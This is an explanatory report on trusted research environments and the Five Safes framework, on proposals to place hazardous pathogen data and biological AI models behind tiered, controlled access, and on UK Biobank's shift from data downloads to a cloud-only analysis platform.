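# What health and genomic data research environments show about hosting hazardous biological AI models

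## What a trusted research environment is and how the Five Safes work

A trusted research environment (TRE) is a controlled computing platform on which approved researchers analyse sensitive data without taking the data away. The National Health Service (NHS) in England calls it a secure data environment, and statisticians often call it a safe setting. British operators include the Office for National Statistics (ONS), the tax authority and Cancer Research UK, according to the *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control for Outputs* (Griffiths, Greci and colleagues, 2019), a manual by people who run TREs. The data are mostly participant-level, with one record per person, and de-identified, meaning the host has removed names and other direct identifiers. Someone with enough outside knowledge might still trace a record to a person. Recent biosecurity proposals would put dangerous pathogen data,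 and AI models trained on them, behind the same kind of controls. The controls now protect the privacy of the people in the records, and whether they would work for pathogen data and models depends on what each control does.

### From posted copies to a shared platform

Before such platforms spread, a public body that wanted scientists to use its data usually sent them a copy. In *Five Safes* (2016), Desai, Ritchie and Welpton describe the two usual precautions. The owner could anonymise the file, assuming users would not help to protect it, or have users sign a confidentiality agreement, assuming they would. Files were sent on CDs, and some CDs went missing. The conditions could also be hard to follow. In one case they knew first-hand, researchers had promised to destroy every copy of a file at the end of the project, including backups, so they loaded the data each working day and removed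 them before the overnight backup. UK Biobank, a health study of 500,000 volunteers, also began by sharing copies. According to its *Oversight Committee Report* (2026), approved researchers from 2012 downloaded de-identified data under a contract that required them to delete the data when their project ended.

Once a data owner sends out a copy, they cannot see who opens it or check that the recipient has deleted it. In a TRE the data stay on the host's servers, and the researcher works on them through a remote connection that feels much like an ordinary desktop. The host can log what the researcher does. Desai and colleagues thought such logs could be much more effective than the cameras in the older supervised reading rooms, whose footage nobody regularly watched. But they also noted that a researcher at home has more freedom to misbehave than one in a supervised room.

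### One researcher and one table

An epidemiologist who wants to know how many patients of a rural surgery take antidepressants, and at what ages, starts with an application. It states her question, the data she needs, who might benefit and what will happen to the data afterwards. A panel then decides whether the use is lawful and ethical. The host also confirms who she is and where she works, and requires her to take a course on handling confidential data.

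She then receives an account and a workspace. The workspace holds the fields her project needs (age, diagnoses, prescriptions) but no names, and it has no open route to the internet. To bring in a list of drug codes, she has to send the file through the airlock, the controlled point for all files entering (ingress) or leaving (egress) the environment. Inside, she works much as she would on her own machine. She can look at individual records, and she makes dozens of tables that nobody else will need to see.

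Eventually she wants one table for a journal article. She submits it to the airlock with a note of which patients it covers and how many people each figure is based on. In the output check, a member of staff, software, or both decide whether the table may leave. The row for patients over 90 contains only four people, so the checker sends the table back. She merges the two oldest age bands, which brings the count to 17, and the checker releases the table. From then on it is an ordinary published table, and the host cannot recall it.

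Platforms differ in how many of these steps they enforce. *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework* (Green and Ritchie, 2023) lists roughly the same steps for a secure research facility.

### The Five Safes

Most British facilities of this kind, and the statistical offices of Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Mexico and Norway, describe their controls with a framework called the Five Safes.

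| Dimension | The question for the host | A typical control |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this an appropriate use of the data? | A panel reviews the application |
| Safe people | Will these researchers follow the rules? | Compulsory training |
| Safe settings | Does the facility limit unauthorised use? | An isolated, logged workspace |
| Safe data | Could the data themselves reveal someone? | Removal of direct identifiers |
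| Safe outputs | Could the results reveal someone? | An output check at the airlock |

The framework began at the ONS, whose board received a proposal at the start of 2003 for a virtual laboratory where academics could analyse confidential records. With it came a scheme that divided the problem into four parts, namely projects, people, settings and outputs. The scheme had no heading for data because it was designed for identifiable records in a closed laboratory. According to Desai and colleagues, its designers added "safe data" in 2007 so that it could also describe files with some or all identifying detail removed. The name "Five Safes" came later, and Desai and colleagues credit it to a web search by an unknown New Zealander. The approach has since entered law. The UK's Digital Economy Act 2017 created accreditation for projects, people, settings and outputs, and an Australian act of 2022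 restated the five safes as "data sharing principles".

Desai and colleagues meant "safe" as a scale, but the word has caused trouble from early on because it sounds absolute. A host can have more or less control under each of the five headings, and it has to judge whether the five together are good enough. Green and Ritchie illustrate this with one dataset released in three ways. On the open internet, nobody checks projects, people, settings or outputs, so protection depends entirely on thorough anonymisation. A licensed download requires a short application and a signed licence, and the owner still reduces the detail in the data, for instance by removing most of the geography. In a secure facility, the other four controls are strong, so the host can leave the records almost intact.

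### No measure of risk

Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts (2020) argue in *Not fit for Purpose* that the Five Safes framework has no scale for measuring how safe each element is. An organisation can adopt the framework and call its data safe without testing whether an outsider could re-identify people. The framework also doesn't favour methods with a mathematical guarantee, such as differential privacy (adding calibrated noise so that no one person's record changes a result by much), over weaker ones. They contrast this with cryptography, where specifications include how long a key of a given size should resist a particular kind of attacker. They also object that the framework assesses risk at a single moment, although people's motives and the outside information that an attacker could link to the data change over time.

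Their other, more damaging complaint is that stricter controls elsewhere do not offset weak vetting of researchers. A stricter remote workspace does not stop a barely vetted researcher from recording his screen and extracting the data with software. A stricter project review relies on a description that he wrote himself, and an output check covers only what he chooses to submit. Culnane and colleagues therefore prefer the image of a house of cards, in which a failure under "safe people" brings down most of the rest. They acknowledge that screen-scraping would be laborious and risky for the attacker, and that a remote platform greatly reduces the chance of losing the whole file to theft.

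Green and Ritchie (Felix Ritchie devised the framework while at the ONS) reply that these critics attacked a straw man by treating "safe" as an absolute standard and then showing that no such standard exists. They admit that the framework has no metric, but fear that a number would look more reliable than it is. They argue that the benefits of a project and the harm from an unknown breach have no common unit. Training changes how well the IT controls work, and the IT changes how often people make mistakes, so nobody can weigh one against the other in isolation. Moving from a download to a secure facility changes the kind of risk as well as the amount. Even the most technical scores of re-identification risk rest on guesses about the attacker's motive, time and prior knowledge, and people behave differently once a system is in place.

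The straw-man charge is only partly fair. Culnane and colleagues also complained that the scale itself has no definition, and Green and Ritchie in effect agree. On dependence the two camps are closer than their tone suggests. Desai and colleagues had told users to treat the dimensions as independent while discussing each one and to judge them jointly at the end; Green and Ritchie write plainly that they are not independent, and express safe use as a function in which people and settings each depend on the other:

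safe use = f(people | setting, setting | people)

The two sides still differ in the kind of person they have in mind. Desai and colleagues report that most breaches by academics are mistakes, and that the next largest group comes from researchers who skip rules they find inconvenient, with no wish to identify anybody. Training and a pleasant workspace can make up for weaknesses elsewhere with people like that, but probably not with one determined insider. The report comes from experienced practitioners, but it includes no counts and can cover only the breaches that somebody noticed.

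Debate about the Five Safes continues. In *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context*, Bailie and Gong (2025) matched the five headings to contextual integrity, a theory that judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting. They found ambiguities in the Five Safes that the theory could help resolve.

### Minimum counts, rounding and differencing

Of the Five Safes, "safe outputs" has the most developed rules. *An introduction to Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* (2026), the Government Analysis Function's guidance for British government statisticians, defines a disclosure as someone learning from released data something "they did not already know about another person or organisation". Disclosure control is the set of statistical rules meant to prevent this.

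The basic rule sets a minimum number of contributors to any published figure. Griffiths and colleagues give the example of a sector with only two companies. If a statistician publishes the sector's turnover as £1,000,000, a company that knows its own share was £400,000 can work out that its rival took £600,000. With three companies, it can no longer work out either rival's exact turnover, so three is the lowest sensible threshold. Data owners choose anything from 3 to 30, and many follow the ONS in using 10. The case for 10 is weaker than its popularity suggests. *10 is the safest number that theres ever been* (2007) attributes the choice to the appeal of a round number, imitation, and a simple ONS simulation, since lost, which suggested that the risk from comparing tables falls steeply once the minimum passes five or six.

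A checker who finds a count that is too low can ask for categories to be merged, as in the epidemiologist's case, or blank the cell. Blanking one cell means blanking others too, because a reader can work out a single missing value from the row total. In an example from the Government Analysis Function's separate guidance on tables, six of twelve cells held a 0 or a 1, and protecting those six meant blanking nine.

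Rounding keeps every cell in a table but can make the counts slightly inaccurate. Rounding to base 3 moves each count to the nearest multiple of three, so 145 becomes 144 and 65 becomes 66. The columns may then no longer add up to their totals. In the guidance's table of births by parents' ages, the rounded cells for fathers aged 30 to 34 sum to 3,099, but the rounded total is 3,096.

None of this treats a table as anything but a single object, and the hardest problem appears when there are two. Suppose the epidemiologist's released table has a row for patients aged 60 to 64: 23 people, of whom 12 take antidepressants and 11 do not. Some months later she asks for the same table restricted to patients without diabetes. The row now reads 22 people, 11 who take antidepressants and 11 who do not. Every count in both rows is above ten, and either table would pass on its own. Subtract one from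 the other:

| Patients aged 60 to 64 | Take antidepressants | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 12 | 11 | 23 |
| Patients without diabetes | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Difference | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The only patient in that age band with diabetes also takes antidepressants, so a neighbour who knows about the diabetes can now infer the antidepressant use.

Statisticians call this differencing. Slides from Safe Researcher Training (2025), a course for people who use such facilities, contain a similar pair of tables and state that the problem has no theoretical solution, only the makeshift one of setting higher minimums. A minimum of 30 would have blocked both of the epidemiologist's rows, along with much harmless research. Rounding would also have helped. The totals would have been 24 and 21, and a reader who subtracted them could conclude only that between one and five patients had diabetes.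 The Government Analysis Function recommends keeping a log of past releases so that analysts can compare a new table with earlier ones, but the log does not cover what other organisations have published about the same people.

Fixed rules block some harmless results and pass some harmful ones, so many specialists prefer to treat them as rules of thumb. Griffiths and colleagues give the example of UK-wide cancer figures, where statisticians often release counts of 2 or 3 because nobody could work out who the patients are. Desai and colleagues recommend this approach for research, and cite a finding that the first system to use it cost about a tenth as much to run as comparable ones in Europe. The approach requires checkers and researchers who understand the statistics.

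### Weights and queries

A biological AI model is trained on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, to predict or design biological properties. Its weights are the numbers set during training. Anyone with a copy of them can run and retrain the model without oversight, just as anyone holding a posted CD of records could use the records as they liked. Someone who queries a model on a host's server receives only its answers, and the host can log the queries, refuse some of them or close the account.

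A researcher who trains a model inside a TRE and wants to export it would submit the weights through the airlock like any other file. Green and Ritchie note that data managers already apply "safe outputs" to machine-learning models as well as statistics, but still disagree about whether an AI system belongs under safe people, safe settings or safe outputs.

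## Proposals to put hazardous biological data and models behind controlled access

Some developers of biological AI models have tried to keep their models from gaining dangerous abilities by excluding virus data from training. EvolutionaryScale excluded viral proteins when training a version of ESM3, its protein-design model. The team behind Evo 2, a language model for DNA, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (plants, animals and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus). Both models then performed worse on tasks involving viruses. In *Bioinfohazards*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who worked on Evo 2, describes its performance on such tasks as effectively random.

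Anyone who downloads an open model can train it further on the data that was excluded. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which several of its authors, including Pannu, continued Evo 2's training on sequences from human-infecting viruses. The retrained model was better than the original at predicting unseen sequences from such viruses and at predicting which variants of SARS-CoV-2 escape immunity. The experiment tested prediction, which is far from designing a working virus, but it shows that an outsider can at least partly undo the exclusion.

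The data for such retraining are easy to find. The US Federal Select Agent Program controls who may physically hold the most dangerous pathogens. Judd (2026) points out in a memo for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium that the program doesn't cover the pathogens' genetic sequences, many of which are in public repositories such as GenBank. Developers also have no agreed list of which data to leave out. Pannu says in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that some make their best guess.

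More than 100 researchers endorsed controls on hazardous biological data at a meeting for the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering. Axios reported that they had endorsed a specific framework, but Bloomfield and colleagues say only that the researchers backed data controls in general and that the framework is meant to help design them.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

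The framework sorts newly created biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what an AI system could learn from the data. The name resembles that of laboratory biosafety levels, but the two systems are otherwise unrelated. In the table, each level includes the security measures of the levels listed above it.

| Level | What an AI system could learn from the data | Access control | Security measures added |
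|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | Optional monitoring | None |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access | Audit logs, download limits, anomaly detection, risk scoring |
| BDL-2 | For virus families that could cause animal pandemics: host range, crossover between species, susceptibility of host populations, stability in the environment, evasion of diagnostics | Identity accreditation | Hardware keys, watermarks |
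| BDL-3 | For virus families likely to infect humans: transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion, resistance to medical countermeasures | Use approval | A TRE, with real-time risk scoring and decoy data |
| BDL-4 | For variants from families likely to cause human pandemics: greater transmissibility, virulence or immune evasion than known natural strains | Pre-screening | Provenance records and facial recognition in the TRE |

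Most biological data would stay at BDL-0, without restrictions. This includes data on disease-causing bacteria, because the definitions of the higher levels mention only viruses. The protein structures and plain genome of a tomato virus or a human cold virus would be BDL-1. Researchers would need an account to get this data, and the host would check that they are legitimate scientists.

BDL-2 would include measurements of how strongly a poultry virus binds to the tissues of different species, if the virus's family could cause an animal pandemic. Researchers would need an accredited identity to access this data. BDL-3 covers data that link a human virus's genes to their effects, such as how fast each variant spreads. Researchers would have to say what model they want to build and why, and get approval for that use. A TRE also becomes mandatory at this level. BDL-4 covers results showing that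 particular changes make a potential pandemic virus spread better or evade immunity. Bloomfield and colleagues call the access control for BDL-4 "pre-screening" but don't explain what it involves.

The proposed review would take place before a laboratory collects any data, not before it publishes a paper. The lead scientist would classify the planned data, ideally with a simple tool from a new independent Pathogen Data Board, and an institutional or regional committee would check the classification within a guaranteed time. The Board itself would review the more concerning experiments.

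The definitions are not ready for such a system. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing US research policy for asking scientists what they could "reasonably anticipate" from an experiment, because non-experts apply such a standard inconsistently. Their own levels use the same phrase, but they describe the levels as preliminary and leave it to the Board to replace the wording with lists of virus families, data types and quantities.

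Nobody has measured what share of biological data would be restricted, though some accounts put it at about 1%. The interviewer on The Cognitive Revolution suggested that BDL-0 might hold 99% of all data, and Pannu called this "a pretty good guess" but said she had no numbers to base it on. The podcast's introduction presented 1% as an estimate. Bloomfield and colleagues write only that BDL-0 holds the vast majority of data. Pannu also guessed that the two highest levels would affect a few dozen laboratories at most, but acknowledged that she could see much less of what private companies produce.

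### Inside the proposed research environment

The TRE in this proposal comes directly from health research. Bloomfield and colleagues organise its requirements under the Five Safes, and their examples include OpenSAFELY in England, the SAIL Databank's research platform and an American COVID-19 data enclave. Approved users would run their code where the data are stored. The host would store only what a project needs and, where possible, would keep numerical summaries of sequences instead of the sequences. The output check would cover dangerous sequences, laboratory protocols and advice on optimisation as well as private information.

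Bloomfield and colleagues concede that health platforms have not shown they can handle large-scale AI training, which may require special computing clusters or a partnership with a large cloud company. Some of the security measures are also immature. Bloomfield and colleagues require confidential computing, which uses special hardware to hide data even from system administrators, at BDL-3 and above. But they also write that keeping data hidden throughout a research process is an unsolved problem and may be impossible.

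They are also unclear about whether a model trained inside can be taken out. They would bar researchers from exporting the raw weights of models trained on high-hazard content, but they also mention safety evaluations required before "model extraction", without saying which models could qualify. In the interview, Pannu says that anyone who shares a model trained on BDL-3 or BDL-4 data should do so securely.

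The larger gap is that the rules would apply only to new data. Sequences already in public repositories would stay there, so the levels would not stop anyone from repeating the Evo 2 retraining. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that functional data, meaning laboratory measurements of what a virus's genes and proteins do, matter more than sequences for the worst capabilities. Such data are expensive to produce and require expertise, which makes them easier to control. This assumption is plausible but unproven. Several existing models predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would have to revise the levels if models can learn enough from sequences.

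### Managed access to the models

Controls on data do not restrict access to a capable model that already exists. Carter and Butchello (2026) address this problem in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. They sort tools into four risk levels and distinguish between giving users the full model (code, data and weights) and letting them use it through an application programming interface (API), where the model stays on the host's servers and users send it requests.

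| Risk level | An example of a tool | Who may have the full model | Who may use the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A predictor of whether proteins will interact | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | A broad protein or genome model without experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | A designer of gene-therapy viruses that evade existing immunity | The same, with a reason for access | Identifiable, legitimate users |
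| 4, high | A model trained on high-risk pathogen genomes and validated with new experiments | The same, with a specific project that needs it | The same, with a reason for access |

An institutional email address may be enough to show that a user is identifiable and legitimate. A user who must give a reason for access would also complete a video call or an identity check and show some link to the scientific community, such as publications. For a specific project, the host would review grant documents and might contact a colleague who knows the plans.

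Under Carter and Butchello's proposal, a vetted scientist may receive the whole model even at the highest risk level. A licence would forbid the scientist to pass it on, but Carter and Butchello acknowledge that someone with a full copy can remove built-in safeguards and share the model without oversight. Health studies used to send out copies of their records under similar contracts. The proposal also gives developers the option, but not the obligation, to have users work with the weights on a protected platform that prevents downloads.

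They cite as precedents UK Biobank's access committee, which checks that applicants are "bona fide researchers", and GISAID, a database of influenza and other virus sequences that requires registration. The framework's user checks are modelled more closely on those of companies that sell synthetic DNA. For high-risk orders, those companies often require more than even the strictest of the framework's checks, sometimes including signed approval from a biosafety officer. The framework also depends on assigning the right risk level, and no established method exists for that. Carter and Butchello offer misuse scenarios and risk factors as a starting point.

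### Vouching for scientists

In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) consider only models offered as a hosted service. They doubt that software can reliably tell whether a newly designed protein is dangerous, so they focus more on who is using the model. They base their approach on the "know your customer" rules that banks follow to prevent money laundering.

A researcher would apply through her university or company, which would confirm her identity and vouch for the proposed use. The host would keep a list of institutions it trusts. While she works, software would compare the model's outputs with known pathogens, and a person would review any match that didn't fit her stated purpose. The reviewer would expect sequences resembling viral proteins from someone developing an influenza vaccine, but would question the same output from a user who had declared a study of mitochondrial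 genomes. The host would also monitor each account over time for patterns that no single request reveals.

Health-data hosts also check where an applicant works, but Feldman and colleagues would leave most of the vetting to the employer. They deliberately let each host set its own review times, appeals process and criteria for trusting an institution. They also want hosts to share lists of excluded users, so a researcher wrongly banned by one platform could lose access to many others, with no guaranteed way to challenge the decision. Feldman and colleagues accept that their scheme cannot cover models that people run on their own machines, and that it offers limited protection against a state that sets up a front institution or against an insider who probes slowly.

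### CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, is planning a platform that would combine data, models and AI agents (systems that can plan and carry out multi-step tasks). *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, by Carter and Olsen, describes access rules that are stricter for datasets and tools whose misuse could be more serious. Another AI agent might watch the system and flag risks.

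CEPI intends to use one tiered access system for privacy, commercial secrets and biosecurity, because the engine would hold human genomes and clinical records as well as pathogen data. It also plans a federated architecture, which generally means data stay with their owners and the platform queries them there. Both ideas are familiar from health research. CEPI promises clear and objective criteria for access at every level, but the governance is still in development, and Carter and Olsen expect the details of the other safeguards to change.

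These proposals share contributors. Sarah Carter co-wrote both the NTI framework and the CEPI plan, and Pannu and Berke contributed to the NTI project as experts. The proposals' agreement on tiered access is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among four independent groups would be.

### Unequal access and delay

Several experts interviewed by Carter and Butchello worried that legitimacy checks favour people at wealthy, established institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Participants at a CEPI workshop in Nairobi in March 2026 asked for decisions about trusted users to consider local context. Foreign scientists might also hesitate to use a platform run by the US government. One interviewee said that some scientists fear that revealing their research interests could lead to funding cuts or intimidation.

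Carter and Butchello reply that hosts should judge unusual cases individually, and that an API can widen access because users don't need powerful computers or the skill to install the model. Whether hosts could vet very large numbers of users this way is a separate problem. Feldman and colleagues would let institutions sponsor independent researchers. That helps people who know someone at a trusted institution, but the institutions still decide who gets access.

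Bloomfield and colleagues largely agree with the critics about bureaucracy. They cite complaints that committees at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) can take months to decide on requests for genetic data, give obscure reasons and leave applicants with little chance of appeal. They propose a fixed deadline for decisions on classification and access, with a right of appeal to a neutral body. They also want Congress to fund a shared TRE platform so that small laboratories can comply. Pannu says in the interview that universities or research collaborations should build such environments to government standards, because many researchers have been unhappy with the ones governments set up.

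An outbreak would put much more pressure on these deadlines. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by an academic at the University of Virginia, argues that much of the early research on SARS-CoV-2, such as studies of how its spike protein binds to human cells, might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions during a significant outbreak. But researchers shared the first genome on 10 January 2020, and vaccine teams were choosing candidates before anyone had declared a pandemic, so a panel would have had to grant the exception before it knew how serious the threat was. A policy could automatically release data on any newly identified human virus and leave review until later, but Bloomfield and colleagues do not specify an automatic release.

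The same academic says in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) that university promotion committees have only recently begun to reward open-source software, and that most would not give similar credit for a model released under managed access. A laboratory would also have to pay to keep the service running for years. NTI proposes that funders offer free or cheap hosting to developers who follow the rules, which would address the cost but not the promotion problem.

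### How much risk the models add

Controlling access is worthwhile only if biological models make an attack more likely or more severe. They might do so by helping novices or by raising the limit of what experts can do (Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield, 2026). One reason for doubt is the shortage of data. The National Academies' report on AI in the life sciences found good datasets scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures, according to *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026). A model will struggle to learn what makes a virus spread if few people have measured it. Bloomfield and colleagues see the cost and expertise such measurements require as a reason to control new ones before AI developers can generally obtain them.

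Another reason is that a digital design cannot cause harm by itself. Feldman and colleagues note that most designs need laboratory testing, which they think requires an institution or formal collaborators. That barrier may be weakening. The podcast's host cites Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, as saying that leading general-purpose models now troubleshoot laboratory experiments from a phone photograph better than the average PhD. However, troubleshooting is only part of laboratory work, and an attacker would still need equipment and materials.

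Pannu accepts that almost any biomedical advance has an imaginable harmful use, and would decide what to restrict by how direct the route to harm is and how bad the result could be. A model that generates complete pandemic-virus genomes offers a fairly direct but still laborious route. A chain of several models that only a state could operate worries her less, because a state has little reason to want a weapon that would infect its own population. Her main concern is small groups and individuals, whom even modest barriers might stop. She told Axios that she was arguing that the worst case is worth preventing, not predicting when a disaster would happen.

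That is a reasonable argument for cheap precautions but a weaker one for expensive platforms. The ESM3 and Evo 2 results measure what a model can predict, but not how much closer access to the model brings someone to making a working pathogen, which researchers would need to know to settle the dispute.

### What already operates

Simple forms of managed access are already in use. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of its protein-structure model, AlphaFold 3, through a server, but gives the weights only to users with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation. Microsoft and the biosecurity organisation IBBIS announced tiered access to data and tools from a study of how AI-designed sequences can evade the screening of DNA orders.

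One US national laboratory in the NTI case studies restricts access more tightly than a TRE does. It holds a detailed model of how epidemics would spread through the American population, runs the scenarios that federal agencies request and briefs them on the results, so the agencies never operate the model themselves. The laboratory is satisfied with the security but finds it hard to publish the work, and the computing needed for each run limits how often anyone can use the model.

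The more ambitious platforms are at an earlier stage. Bloomfield and colleagues are still asking Congress to fund theirs, and Carter and Olsen write that technical development of CEPI's engine is "just beginning". Judd cites UK Biobank, whose data have led to more than 18,000 publications, as an example of what well-governed biological data can produce.

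## UK Biobank's move from downloads to a cloud-only platform

UK Biobank became a trusted research environment (TRE) in stages over more than a decade. It recruited volunteers aged 40 to 69 between 2006 and 2010. They answered questions about their health, gave blood, urine and saliva, and let the study follow their medical records. When UK Biobank opened the collection to researchers in March 2012, it offered more than 1,000 pieces of information on the volunteers, according to Medical Xpress (2012).

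### Twelve years of downloads

At first, applicants had to specify a research question, and UK Biobank supplied data for that question. In 2016 and 2017, as genetic data on the volunteers became available, its access committee began approving projects with broader datasets and no fixed hypothesis. Applications from abroad rose substantially, especially from the US. By mid-2024, researchers on more than 4,000 projects had downloaded participant-level data, according to UK Biobank's oversight committee.

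UK Biobank described this arrangement, too, in terms of the Five Safes. For safe settings, it relied on a contract requiring the recipient's institution to keep the data secure. For safe outputs, its staff reviewed researchers' publications. It did not control the computers that held the data or the files that left them. The committee says UK Biobank used this arrangement because the software and computing behind today's secure environments did not exist in 2012. That explanation is reasonable for a study of this size with users all over the world, although the ONS had received its proposal for a virtual laboratory nine years earlier.

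### A platform for whole genomes

In 2018 four drug companies (Amgen, AstraZeneca, GSK and Johnson & Johnson) agreed to help pay for sequencing every participant's whole genome. The files would be too large to send to laboratories. They totalled 27.5 petabytes (27.5 million gigabytes) when UK Biobank released them in November 2023, according to *Optimizing UK biobank cloud-based research analysis platform*. In 2019 the charitable foundation Wellcome committed £20 million to a platform where researchers could analyse the genomes without moving them. After an open tender, UK Biobank hired DNAnexus, an American software company, to build the Research Analysis Platform on servers that Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs in the UK.

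UK Biobank (2020) presented the platform mainly as a way to widen access and mentioned security only briefly. Downloads suited institutions that could afford to store and process huge files. On the platform, researchers anywhere could do the same work faster and "at much lower cost". AWS pledged $1.5 million of free computing for early-career researchers and those in low- and middle-income countries.

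The four companies began using the platform in late 2020, and UK Biobank opened it to all approved researchers on 28 September 2021. Downloads continued for almost three more years, although DNAnexus' press release, *Innovative cloud-based research analysis platform launched to increase scale and accessibility* (2021), said the platform "replaces these time-intensive data downloads". Whole genomes never left the platform, but researchers could download health records, questionnaires and clinic measurements from it or from UK Biobank's old system. UK Biobank had focused much less on restricting what researchers could take out than on restricting who could log in.

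Use of the platform grew quickly from a low base. DNAnexus (2023) reported more than 5,000 users after two years. Borfitz (2024), in *UK Biobank Pivoting to Platform-Only Model For Big Data Sharing*, reported about 7,000 users at a time when more than 30,000 researchers had registered with UK Biobank. By July 2024, about a third of active projects used only the platform.

### Platform by default

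UK Biobank decided in May 2024 to end downloads, told researchers on 5 July and finished changing the download permissions in August. New projects would have to work on its cloud platform. About 3,000 existing projects could keep their downloaded copies until their contracts ended, with the last contract ending in April 2027, but could get new data only on the platform. UK Biobank also stopped updating the dataset until the last quarter of 2024 so that old and new projects would have the same data during the changeover.

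By now security was one of the main reasons for the move. UK Biobank told researchers that it needed more secure control over who could access participants' data and where the data were stored, as well as a simpler way to distribute updates. Its chief executive, Rory Collins, told The Transmitter (2024), a neuroscience news site, that he also thought the change would improve UK Biobank's chances of obtaining participants' GP records, which it lacked. But in 2025 UK Biobank, NHS England and the government agreed to keep GP records off the platform until it had an output check.

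UK Biobank enforced its ban on downloads only partly by technical means, because it did not check the files researchers took out. It marked the files it supplied as non-downloadable and had DNAnexus do the same in thousands of existing workspaces. But researchers needed to take out their results, so the platform let them download files they had created. A user could therefore copy participants' records into a new file and download it as a result. UK Biobank relied on training and the contract to prevent this. In 2026, sellers offered records that had apparently left the platform this way.

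### Learning to use it

Before working on the platform, every researcher had to complete training that included a Medical Research Council course on confidentiality and data protection. In the second half of 2024, UK Biobank had to train tens of thousands of people from existing projects. Stephanie Noble, a neuroscientist at Northeastern University, had just spent a month designing an analysis and planning its budget. She told The Transmitter that her preparations were on hold until she could get the training.

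The platform offered RStudio, Jupyter notebooks and standard genetics programs, and users could install their own software. As of June 2024, Stata and SAS, two other statistics packages, had not yet been added, though they were possible additions. Holmes Lab's *Downloading Data from UK Biobank* shows new users how to log in to the project's workspace, choose a notebook or a command line, install any missing software libraries and query the tables through a database. Avram Holmes, who runs the lab, had complained publicly in July 2024 that the move to a cloud-only platform would stifle innovation.

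Someone who can program can manage these steps, but moving an established pipeline is harder. A laboratory may have spent years building a chain of programs for its university's computers, and has to make all of it work in the new environment. Elvisha Dhamala of the Feinstein Institutes for Medical Research pointed out that imaging researchers often adjust and rerun an analysis several times. Reruns cost little or nothing on a local network, but a commercial cloud charges for each one.

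UK Biobank's support team receives about 750 requests in a typical week. According to the oversight committee, 35% concern applications and registration, 17% contracts and payments, 15% the data and 8% the platform. Users therefore ask for help with paperwork far more often than with software, though the figures exclude anyone who asked a colleague or gave up.

Mark Effingham, UK Biobank's deputy chief executive, told Borfitz that managing the change was the organisation's biggest challenge at the time. He expected researchers who were used to their own machines to accept the platform once they saw what it could do, but many imaging researchers did not accept it.

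### The imaging researchers' letter

On 11 July 2024, six days after the announcement, UK Biobank's leaders received a 12-page statement signed by more than 100 neuroimaging and other imaging researchers. According to The Transmitter, which obtained a copy, the researchers argued that analyses cost up to ten times more on the platform than on their institutions' computers, and that the platform was "technically too limited" for imaging data. They asked UK Biobank to exempt everyone who worked with bulk imaging data until it had solved both problems. Alan Evans of McGill University, who signed the statement, did not mind UK Biobank offering a platform but objected to making it compulsory. He said researchers already had better systems of their own, which had cost them millions.

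The signatories were also disappointed that UK Biobank had not consulted the imaging community beforehand. They wrote that sudden decisions made it risky to plan work around UK Biobank's data, because researchers might invest heavily and then lose access. Maryann Martone, a neuroscientist at the University of California, San Diego, thought only a crisis could justify such an abrupt change. Effingham had given some warning in June, telling a trade publication that UK Biobank would soon be "platform-only", but that was no substitute for consultation.

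UK Biobank's reply arrived on 18 July. Evans said that it repeated the website's statement that researchers could apply for a download exemption or extra computing credits, and that it did not address the difficulties set out in the letter. Effingham told The Transmitter that UK Biobank had been talking to researchers, including imaging specialists, since 2021. He promised that its imaging working group would discuss the letter in detail and that its access committee would consider the grounds for exemptions.

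UK Biobank has since largely accepted the criticism of the platform's tools. Its oversight committee wrote in 2026 that the platform could support most research in mid-2024, except for some image analysis and other work that needed heavy computing. The committee also says the exemption process arose from the imaging researchers' complaint, although the July announcement had already mentioned exemptions for exceptional cases.

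The cost claim is harder to judge. "Up to" ten times describes the worst case, and many universities pay for their own computing centres, so a laboratory may pay almost nothing to use one. UK Biobank's promise of lower costs makes most sense for a laboratory that would otherwise buy storage and computers, so both claims could be right for different laboratories. The complaint also went beyond imaging. Timothy Raben, a statistical geneticist at Michigan State University, calculated that his annual research expenses would double if he ran everything on the platform. But Franco Pestilli of the University of Texas at Austin, who signed the letter, thought that people studying topics such as lifestyle and ageing might manage well enough.

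Pestilli also worried about the longer term. If researchers have to spend their grants on commercial clouds, university and national computing centres may become obsolete, and fewer people would have the expertise to host and analyse large datasets.

### Exemptions from the download ban

UK Biobank's *Applying for a data access exemption* gives three grounds for an exemption: software that the platform does not yet support, prohibitive costs, and a need for more graphics processors (GPUs, the chips generally used to train AI models) than the platform can provide. Applicants had to explain why particular data needed to leave the platform, name everyone who would handle participant-level data, supply their organisation's security policy, and agree to report any breach. The access committee, which met quarterly, considered whether free computing credits would solve the problem instead. Successful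 applicants could download specific data, such as raw scans, for a limited time, but genome sequences always had to stay on the platform.

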